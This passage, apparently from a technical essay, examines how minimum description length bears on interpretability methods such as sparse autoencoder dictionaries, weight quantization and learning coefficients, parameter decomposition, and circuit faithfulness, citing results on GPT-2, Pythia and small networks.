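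The penalty works as a noise tolerance. If every active entry adds λ to the total, using an entry lowers the total only when it removes more than λ from the squared error. *HiPACE* (2026) derives, for a synthetic model and under some simplifying assumptions, that a detail of size α gets its own active entry only if α² is greater than λ, and otherwise stays in the error. TopK instead limits the size of the description, as the structure function does, without limiting the error. A larger dictionary usually lowers the error for the same number of active entries, because more specific entries fit more closely.

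### Counting the bits

To send one activation, a sender names the active entries and states their coefficients. With L active entries, a dictionary of D entries and B bits for each coefficient, this takes at most about

L(B + log₂ D)

bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the formula to a dictionary for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per coefficient, each token takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. They note that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the dictionary leaves 7% of the variance unexplained.

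They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one entry is active at a time. They give the description length as 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006. The larger figure comes from multiplying by the 7 bits for the coefficient instead of adding them. Such a dictionary is impractical mainly because it would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries.

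The bits needed to describe the dictionary also matter in less extreme cases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens of text. The table uses their figures for four of these dictionaries to estimate how many bits per token an exact description takes. The estimate assumes 7 bits per coefficient and 8 bits per number in the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits spread over the 300 million tokens. It treats the error as Gaussian noise of equal size in all 768 directions, so lowering the squared error from a to b shortens the description by (768/2) log₂(a/b) bits.

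| Dictionary entries | Active entries | Squared error | Bits for active entries | Bits saved on the error | Bits for the dictionary | Total compared with smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 284 | 0.1 | −10 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 449 | 1.0 | −74 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 482 | 2.0 | −28 |

The dictionary with 49,152 entries gives the shortest total description. The widest dictionary has a smaller error, but naming its entries takes more bits than that saves. With fewer than about 4 million tokens of text, the narrow dictionary would give the shortest description, because the one with 49,152 entries takes about 297 million more bits to state. Similarly, including the warming trend shortened the description of the temperature record only once there were enough readings.

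A receiver who doesn't need an exact copy may prefer another dictionary. If a squared error of 2.72 is acceptable, the narrow dictionary describes each token in 584 bits. The dictionary with 49,152 entries would give a shorter description only if it reached the same error with 25 or fewer active entries. If the error must stay below 1.3, the two narrower dictionaries in the table aren't accurate enough with these settings.

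The gaps in the table also depend on the code, which records the order of the active entries even though that order doesn't matter. Leaving it out would save about 134 bits with the narrowest dictionary and 172 with the best one, which would widen the gap between them by half.

The same activations have a far shorter exact description. The network computes them from the text, so a receiver who has the network needs only the text. Naming one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes 15.6 bits. Sending the network's roughly 124 million weights, at 32 bits each, adds 13 bits per token when spread over 300 million tokens. About 29 bits per token are enough to reproduce the activations, but a person reading those bits wouldn't learn what the activations represent.

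Researchers who use dictionaries accept a much longer description because they can read its parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues make this readability a formal requirement, which they call independent additivity. Someone must be able to understand each entry by itself, and the explanation of several entries together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Researchers can use MDL to choose between dictionaries that meet this requirement, but the requirement does not come from MDL.

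### Choosing a dictionary by description length

In 2024, researchers usually judged dictionaries by how small an error they achieved with how few active entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues objected that this favours ever wider dictionaries with ever fewer active entries, and ends with a dictionary that simply lists the data. They proposed to choose by description length instead:

1. Fix a tolerance, either for the squared error or for how much worse the network predicts when the approximation replaces the activation.
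2. Train autoencoders of various sizes that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Calculate the average number of bits each dictionary needs, and choose the one that needs fewest.

The method was tested on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, rather than on a network's activations. At a mean squared error of 0.0150, wide dictionaries with few active entries learned shapes close to whole digits, while narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments or blurs. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

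The result favours a single best description once the tolerance is fixed, so the method meets McAllister's demand about preset tolerances. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which become negligible per image with enough data. MNIST has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so a dictionary of 1,000 entries, at 5 bits per pixel, would add about 65 bits per image. Including these bits would count further against the widest dictionaries.

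Ayonrinde and colleagues also used description length to judge feature splitting, in which several narrow entries replace a general one. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has an entry for each property, and another has three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, because it uses one entry instead of two when both properties are present. If the properties are independent, specifying which entries are active takes 0.954 bits per input with the second dictionary and 0.938 with the first. If both are present in 8% of inputs, the second takes only 0.685 bits, while the first still takes 0.938. Splitting therefore shortens the description only when the two properties often occur together.

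These figures assume that the sender encodes each entry separately. A code that used information about which entries occur together would take 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second, whichever dictionary it used. Under such a code, the two dictionaries are equally good descriptions at the same level of detail. One gives a shorter description only because of the requirement that people can understand each entry by itself.

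### Larger dictionaries

If networks had one natural set of parts, increasing the dictionary size should eventually stop revealing new parts. Leask and colleagues looked for a unique and complete set whose parts could not be broken down further. They compared dictionaries by moving entries from a larger one into a smaller one and checking how the error changed.

Some moved entries reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others increased it, because the smaller dictionary already had a similar entry and the same information was now counted twice. Leask and colleagues predicted which would happen from the cosine similarity of the entries' directions, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. They set the boundary at 0.7 for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 entries in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below 0.7 when compared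 with the 768 in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

The new entries are evidence of several levels of detail. They add to the smaller dictionary without contradicting it, as the daily wave adds to the yearly one. But no level stands out, since each doubling in size across the eight dictionaries lowered the error by 6% to 18%, with no sharp drop of the kind Bédard and Bergeron look for. Choosing a size therefore means deciding how much error to accept, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to pick whichever size suits the task.

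The entries with counterparts in the smaller dictionary are harder to classify. Some combine several smaller ones. To find out how common this was, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary from a set of 2,304 basic entries. It expressed the entry for Albert Einstein as a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the basic entries picked the right large entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the basic entries accounted for only 55% of the variance in the large ones, which means that much of the large entries' content is not a simple combination of basic ones.

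Two dictionaries can describe the same activations at the same level of detail when one combines features that the other lists separately. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each pair such as "blue square". Both can reproduce every coloured shape exactly. The penalty on active entries favours the nine, since only one is active at a time. Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary favours the six, and the difference grows with the number of colours and shapes. With 100 of each, separate entries take 200 lists of 768 numbers, or about 1.2 million bits, while combined ones take 10,000 lists, or about 61 million. Researchers could therefore use a full MDL comparison to choose between dictionaries that look equally good when they count only errors and active entries.

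### Different random seeds

A value called the seed determines the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the matches as close as possible overall. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

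Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest available counterpart had a similarity of only 0.10.

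Tolerance for noise can be a reason to choose between a small dictionary and a large one, but it gives no reason to prefer either of these two, which have the same size, data and number of active entries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between the dictionaries to the many solutions training can converge to. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses.

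How much dictionaries disagree depends on the method. In the same study, overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active entries, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for the older kind of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the coefficients. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of entries matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training method was robust to a change of seed.

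Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirm that dictionaries depend on the seed but show that the disagreement matters less than the counts suggest. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text as usual left about 8% in the unstable group. (These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different networks and a stricter definition of a match.)

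The unstable entries were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Because the unstable entries are so rarely active, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing them still degraded the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

No single unstable entry reappeared reliably across seeds, but together the unstable entries covered nearly the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were unrelated, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost every time. Entries for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions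 describe the same plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable entry in a real network arises this way.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic methods found plausible meanings for many entries, but few entries reappeared with another seed. They call this a dead-salmon control, after the kind of spurious brain scan that Millhouse discusses. The result shows that a plausible label is weak evidence that an entry describes something in the network.

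Curved shapes allow even more alternative dictionaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, find that language models represent the days of the week in a ring, and that colours, ages and temperatures also lie on smooth curves or surfaces. A dictionary can capture a ring with a few entries that act as coordinates for its plane, or with many entries that each cover a short stretch of the ring. They say that different seeds may therefore give different but equally valid dictionaries. They find that autoencoders in practice mix the two approaches and use more entries than they need. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise argues that the usual training objective favours extra directions within such a region over a minimal set of coordinates.

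For a ring, the noise tolerance can decide between a set of discrete entries and a pair of coordinates. If all positions are equally common, seven evenly spaced entries, with one active at a time, leave about 6.5% of the variance unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6%. Two coordinates leave none unexplained, but both must be active. Someone who needs only the day of the week might prefer the seven entries, and someone who needs an exact position might prefer the coordinates. The coordinates determine which of the seven entries is active, but they don't include the entries themselves, whereas the finer description of the temperature record included the coarser one.

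Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can be equally accurate while activating different entries for the same input. They also give conditions under which independently trained autoencoders find nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same entries. The entries that are active together must be distinct enough from one another and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the error must approach zero.

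With artificial data that met these conditions fairly well, an improved autoencoder left almost no error, and 99.7% of the entries active in either of two runs were active in both. This overlap was lower on real activations. For Pythia 160M with 40 active entries, TopK autoencoders reached 40%, so about 23 of the 40 entries matched. Allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap to 63%, or about 31 entries, but slightly increased the error. The version with the smallest error reached only 38%, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. If they are right, some of the disagreement between runs comes from the limits of the search and not from a tie between equally good descriptions.

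### Nested dictionaries

The penalty on active entries can also damage the general entries in a large dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 entries, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding entry no longer responded to "Lily" because a new entry responded to that name instead, an effect called feature absorption.

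Code lengths show why absorption happens. In a dictionary of 25,000 entries, each active entry takes about 22 bits, including 7 for its coefficient. If the entry for "Lily" already includes the information that the word is female, the sender saves about 22 bits each time the name occurs by leaving out the general "female" entry. This saving depends on using a crude code. A code that took into account that "Lily" implies "female" could leave both entries active and use almost no bits for the second. Ayonrinde and colleagues had made a similar point about "bird" and "animal", and suggested arranging entries in trees.

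Bussmann and colleagues solve this by nesting the dictionaries, and the method is named after Russian dolls. The first few entries must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors at all these sizes. A general entry can't depend on later, more specific ones to fill its gaps, because the smaller groups must reconstruct the activation without them.

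In a test on artificial data with known general and specific features, an ordinary autoencoder switched off the general entry whenever a specific one was active, while a nested autoencoder kept both. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active entries per token, the nested one had much less absorption and a slightly larger error. The extra error arises because the coarse description must be part of the fine one, and successive refinement can add error for the same reason.

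Nesting makes the levels compatible, much as Petersen expects partial explanations to be. It doesn't show that the network itself has levels, because Bussmann and colleagues either fix the group sizes in advance or draw them at random during training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that the method's general entries stay active but often weaken when a specific entry is strong. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that the method doesn't identify which specific entries belong to which general one.

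*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same entries across seeds or levels of sparsity. It may make them more stable, though. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related method that nests the number of active entries instead of the size of the dictionary. It reduced the share of unstable entries from 9.8% to 2.8%, while the variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%.

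### What the error contains

The error of a sparse autoencoder differs from the noise in the artificial temperature record, which was random and had no further effect. A network computes its activations exactly, so they contain no measurement error, and later layers receive the part that the dictionary misses along with the rest.

Researchers can test whether the network uses that part by removing it. They replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the network finish its calculation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Leask and colleagues score the results on a scale where 100% means no loss of performance and 0% means performance as poor as when the activation is replaced with zeros. Their smallest GPT-2 dictionary scored 91.5% and their largest 98.0%. Both would have scored 100% if the error had no effect. With an average activation as the baseline instead of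 zeros, the scores are 87.6% and 97.0%, so the measured effect depends on the baseline. Some of the loss may also arise because a reconstruction is unlike anything the network normally processes.

Part of one dictionary's error can be a pattern that another dictionary captures. The dictionary of 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had no similar entry. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on inputs that activated the "make sure" entry and 2.70 on the rest. The larger dictionary also did worse on those inputs, but the difference was about half as big (2.52 against 2.23). A researcher with only the smaller dictionary would have counted the missing information as noise.

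Squared error also weights every direction equally, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. A small error in one direction could therefore change the output more than a large error in another. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for this by letting investigators set the tolerance in terms of the network's predictions. The best dictionary by that measure may include weak signals that the network uses and omit strong ones that it doesn't.

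## Short descriptions of a network's weights

People can also describe a network's weights with more or less accuracy. GPT-2 Small's weights take about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, but small changes to them hardly affect its predictions, so a much shorter description may be enough. How short it can be depends on how much worse the predictions are allowed to get. Researchers measure this by the rise in loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is a code length per token, so a limit on its rise is a kind of noise tolerance.

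### The volume of nearby weights

Suppose the sender and receiver agree on a range for each weight. The ranges form a box with one dimension per weight, and every point in the box is a possible network. The trained weights lie in a region of networks whose loss is at most ε higher, and the sender can describe any point in that region. If the region fills a fraction f of the box and both sides have the same list of random points in the box, the first point inside the region will be at about position 1/f in the list. Sending that position takes about log₂(1/f) bits, so a larger region gives a shorter description.

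Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this region shrinks as ε falls. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its volume is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The description takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, so halving the allowance adds about λ bits. The value of λ depends on how the loss rises around the trained weights, as three examples with only two weights show:

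- If the extra loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area and adds one bit, so λ is 1.
- If the extra loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the region is a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε adds half a bit, so λ is 1/2.
- If the extra loss is w₁⁴, small changes matter even less, and λ is 1/4.

When all d weights of a model matter in the first way, λ is d/2. Setting ε to 1/n then gives (d/2) log₂ n bits, the same number as for the parameters in the temperature record. Neural networks have a smaller λ because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. For example, if a network multiplies a number by one weight and then by another, doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the result unchanged.

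Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a two-part code can exploit this redundancy. For n data points, it needs about λ log n more bits than a code based on the true source. They assume that some setting of the weights matches the source exactly and that the data points are independent, which they concede is a serious weakness for language. In this code, the best ε is proportional to 1/n, so minimising the total length sets the tolerance, as it did for the temperature record.

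The amount of data can also change which weights are best. Suppose a network has a simple solution with a λ of 100 and a complex one with a λ of 200, and the complex one's loss is 0.01 nats lower per token. The simple solution gives the shorter total description up to about 117,000 tokens, and beyond that the complex one does. For either solution alone, the number of bits rises steadily as ε falls, so no value of ε stands out.

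### Rounding the weights of language models

Urdshals and colleagues compared λ with how coarsely they could round a network's weights, a form of compression called quantization. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, in copies saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. Rounding each weight to one of q evenly spaced values takes log₂ q bits per weight. For each copy, they looked for the smallest q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. With loss measured in natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 reduces the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens to about 61% of its original value. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend near that increase.

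To estimate λ, they let the weights vary randomly near their trained values and measured the average rise in loss. A large rise means few nearby networks work well. The estimated λ and the smallest acceptable q increased together. Over a range of training steps, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Other allowances gave curves of similar shape.

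This is weaker evidence than the fit suggests. Both quantities generally rise during training, so they would correlate even without a direct connection. The fits also leave out some of the saved copies. The theory predicts a straight line between λ and the number of bits, log₂ q, but Urdshals and colleagues describe the line as relating λ to bits in one place and to q in another. Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. The results from replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly agreed with λ, although the largest model's compressibility stopped changing late in training. Removing parts of the attention layers gave curves too irregular to compare.

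The estimates of λ are also only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. At an allowance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula without its constant gives a few hundred bits for a whole language model, which cannot be right as an absolute figure. Urdshals and colleagues call the estimates unrealistic and compare them only within a single model, using the same settings.

Even rounding uses the available volume inefficiently. Their argument connecting λ to rounding requires only that one grid cell be no larger in volume than the region of good networks. For the strip above, with ε at 0.0001, this allows cells about 0.1 wide. Rounding could then move w₁ by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times ε, because the cell is wider than the strip even though its area is small enough. A grid with equal spacing has to be fine in every direction to be fine in one, so it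 wastes bits on weights that don't matter.

### Training for a short description

A training objective can also include the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. They compared MDL with the usual penalties on large weights, L1 (on absolute size) and L2 (on squared size). A small weight can still take many bits to describe. Their code writes each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes few bits, while the smaller number 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes many.

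The strings came from six artificial languages, such as aⁿbⁿ, in which every string is a run of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s. Training began from networks that already predicted each language perfectly. A genetic algorithm then altered the networks and kept those that scored best under each objective. The table gives the size of the network in bits and how much longer the encoded test strings are than under the best possible code.

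| Language | Starting network | After MDL | After L1 | Extra length, MDL | Extra length, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 460 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 366 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 753 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 1,629 | 2.0% | 16.1% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | 1,268 | −0.4% | 1.0% |
| Simplified English | 870 | 414 | 1,215 | 2.0% | 12.6% |

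MDL kept the perfect solution or found a much shorter network that was nearly as good. L2 did worse than L1 on the test strings in every language. But Abudy and colleagues go too far when they say that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations. For parentheses with brackets, MDL chose a network that was 252 bits shorter than the perfect one but needed about 9 more bits to encode the training strings. At that rate, the perfect network would need about 29 times as much training data to have the shorter total description. For simplified English, the shorter network gave zero probability to something that occurs in the test strings, so Abudy and colleagues had to replace the zeros with a tiny probability to keep the code length finite.

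Much of the advantage also came from letting the networks grow. When only the weights could change, every method stayed within 1.3% of the best possible code on the three simplest languages. The method is hard to scale up because gradient descent, the usual way of training large networks, needs an objective that changes smoothly, and the number of bits in a fraction jumps as the weight changes.

### Splitting the weights into components

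Knowing how many bits the weights need doesn't tell anyone what they do. Parameter decomposition tries to find out by splitting the weights into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component assigns a number to every weight in the network, although most of these numbers may be zero. The method has three aims:

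1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Each component is as simple as possible.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Ideally, one component would contain everything those weights contribute to storing the fact. Removing that component would change the output only when the network uses the fact.

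The idealised measure of description length for an input x is the total rank of the components in use,

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_{c,l}),

where P_{c,l} is the part of component c in weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the input uses the component and 0 if it doesn't. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and the rank of any matrix is how many of these it takes to build it. Specifying a rank-one matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A low total rank therefore means that few numbers specify the machinery in use. Rank is hard to minimise directly, so Braun and colleagues penalise a smoother quantity. They use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keep the k largest contributors and train those to reproduce the output.

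They tested the method on small networks whose parts they knew. One network represented five input features in only two dimensions, so the features overlapped. The method recovered five components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could have found at most two.

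Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, though some components also partly computed a second one. When k, the number of components the method had to activate, exceeded the number of functions in use, the method spread one function over several components. Braun and colleagues found more components that combined two functions when the same task ran across two layers.

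### Removing the rest in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two later versions that do not fix k. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from 2025, builds components out of rank-one pieces, each belonging to a single weight matrix. A second network looks at the activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The method then multiplies the piece by

g + (1 − g)r,

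where r is a random number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training lowers the importances as far as it can while keeping the output close to the original.

Removing unimportant components in random combinations is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If they were all removed at once, a decomposition could reproduce every output perfectly by having a separate component for each training input and marking only that one as important. It would list the answers without describing how the network works. Random removal leaves some of the supposedly unimportant components switched on, where they interfere with the important one and make the output wrong.

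Random sampling can still miss the most damaging combinations. The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for values of r that make the output as bad as possible, and trains the pieces so that these values do less damage. It also penalizes pieces that are important too often.

### A small language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens, and split the other 24 matrices, which together have about 28 million weights, into 38,912 pieces. By the end of training, 9,972 pieces had an average importance above one in a million, and the model used 205 of them for a typical token.

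This is a short description of what one token uses, not of the whole network. Depending on which matrices they come from, the 205 pieces contain about 315,000 to 787,000 numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights. All 9,972 pieces contain 15 to 38 million numbers, so listing them might take as much space as listing the original weights. A full two-part code would have to include those numbers and the small remainder that the pieces leave out.

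Many pieces have recognisable roles. In the attention layers, which move information between tokens, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Designers divide each attention layer into separate units called heads, and researchers usually study attention head by head. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces, active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, that directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect.

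The number of pieces in use changed little when the method was allowed more or fewer of them. With between half and four times the main allowance, 6,500 to 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that imitates a layer's calculation, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The decomposition therefore avoids one of the choices that led to different dictionaries of activations. Some pieces still overlap. One responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is", another responds to "it" alone, and the two have largely overlapping effects when they interact with the same third piece.

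### Choosing the penalties

The number of pieces still depends on how heavily investigators weight each penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical network with 64 circuits in groups of eight. The circuits in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix, and only one circuit in the network is active at a time. The penalty on total importance is the same for 64 pieces as for eight, because one piece is important on each input either way, but the penalty on frequent use favours 64.

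To see how the penalties trade off, suppose two circuits are each needed 500 times in a batch, and their weights add up to a rank-one matrix, so one piece could implement both. If importances are always 0 or 1, a piece that is important N times adds N to the importance penalty and N log₂(1 + N) to the frequency penalty, before the investigator multiplies each penalty by its coefficient.

| Times both circuits are needed together | Importance penalty, one piece | Importance penalty, two pieces | Frequency penalty, one piece | Frequency penalty, two pieces |
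|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,967 | 8,969 |
| 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 9,399 | 8,969 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 8,834 | 8,969 |

Two pieces are better if the circuits are never needed together, and one is better if they are needed together 100 times. At 50 times, the frequency penalty is lower with two pieces but the importance penalty is lower with one, so training favours two only if the frequency penalty has more than about 12% of the weight of the importance penalty. The same network can therefore be described as one piece or two, and both descriptions reproduce its output equally well.

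An MDL argument supports the frequency penalty. An error in a piece's weights does harm each time the network uses the piece, so a frequently used piece needs more precise weights. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a piece used twice as often needs half a bit more precision per weight. The precision of a parameter depends on the number of temperature readings in the same way. However, Bushnaq and colleagues chose the penalty's exact formula mainly by trial and error and do not claim it is the best one.

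Some splitting instead comes from faults in the method. In the stochastic version, an importance penalty that was too strong split components that should have stayed whole. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this largely disappeared after they stopped the method from multiplying pieces by negative numbers. They can also merge pieces into larger components with a separate MDL procedure, which has its own setting that trades off the number of components against their complexity. They did not tune that setting carefully and rarely used the merged components.

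### Deciding what counts as unimportant

After the penalties are fixed, an investigator must still choose a cutoff for importance below which to leave a piece out. The table shows the loss for different cutoffs, without the small remainder.

| What the network keeps | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 |
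| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 hardly affects the loss but makes the pieces easier to interpret. Given several inputs on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, a language model picked out the odd one much more reliably with the higher threshold. But the pieces with zero importance still help the network predict. Removing them all raises the loss by 0.22 over keeping every piece, and keeping random amounts of them recovers almost half of that. The version that keeps just the pieces with importance above 0 predicts only as well as the original network did after 11.8% of its training.

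The strength of the adversary is another tolerance. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original output (the extra code length from using the altered predictions in place of the original ones) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some of these combinations change the output drastically.

But demanding complete robustness could rule out good decompositions. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add a disturbance of 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, so they cancel. An adversary that removes only the circuits pushing downwards leaves a disturbance of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest deciding how much robustness to require by asking which pieces someone might want to remove, and on which inputs. As Dennett would expect, the answer depends on the investigator's purposes.

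They also propose replacing the importances with cut-off points. For each input, a trained function would predict the level of accuracy at which each piece becomes necessary. One decomposition could then give a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one, much as Kolmogorov's structure function gives a best model at each level of complexity.

### Describing the weights or the computation

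Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. For example, the second attention layer has 15 active pieces for queries and 48 for keys, the two sets of numbers that determine which tokens attend to which. Listing the pieces takes only 63 entries, but they can interact in 720 query-key pairs, and the strength of each interaction depends on the head and the distance between the tokens.

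The other layers pass sums of pieces through curved functions, so the effect of one piece can depend on which others are active. Early tests suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider this settled. Their diagrams show how pieces influence one another, but calculating the output still requires the original network. They have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and regard finding one as an open problem.

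## Whether a network's computation has one best explanation

To understand how a network reaches its answers, researchers often look for a circuit or an algorithm. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, such as neurons or attention heads, that performs one task. An algorithm is a list of simpler steps that match the network's activations. A full explanation needs both, to show where the computation happens and what it consists of.

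Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by switching off everything outside it and checking how often it still gives the same output as the whole network. If the outputs match on 95% of inputs, the other 5% are noise in the same sense as the remainder in the temperature record.

### Circuit size and faithfulness

A typical circuit search removes every part whose removal changes the output by less than some threshold. A low threshold leaves a large circuit that behaves almost exactly like the network. Raising the threshold usually gives smaller and less faithful circuits. Plotting size against faithfulness gives a curve much like Kolmogorov's structure function, except that it counts parts instead of bits. A search that tests one part at a time may keep more parts than necessary, so its curve is only an upper bound on the smallest circuit size at each level of faithfulness.

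He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculated exact points on such a curve by trying every subset of a limited set of parts. For each subset, they copied in the parts' activations from a run on a different input, rather than switching parts off, and checked whether the network then answered as if it had read that other input. The circuit size at a threshold of 0.9 is the smallest number of parts for which this works more than 90% of the time.

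He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and all 30 were always right. At the 0.9 threshold, the circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also tested GPT-2 Small and five models of the same design that differed only in their random seed on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small needed three attention heads, and the other five models needed two each. At a threshold of 0.95, some of those five needed three.

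The claim "two heads carry the answer" can therefore be true at one tolerance and false at a slightly stricter one. The count can also change even when little else changes. In one model, the circuit size at 0.95 went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training.

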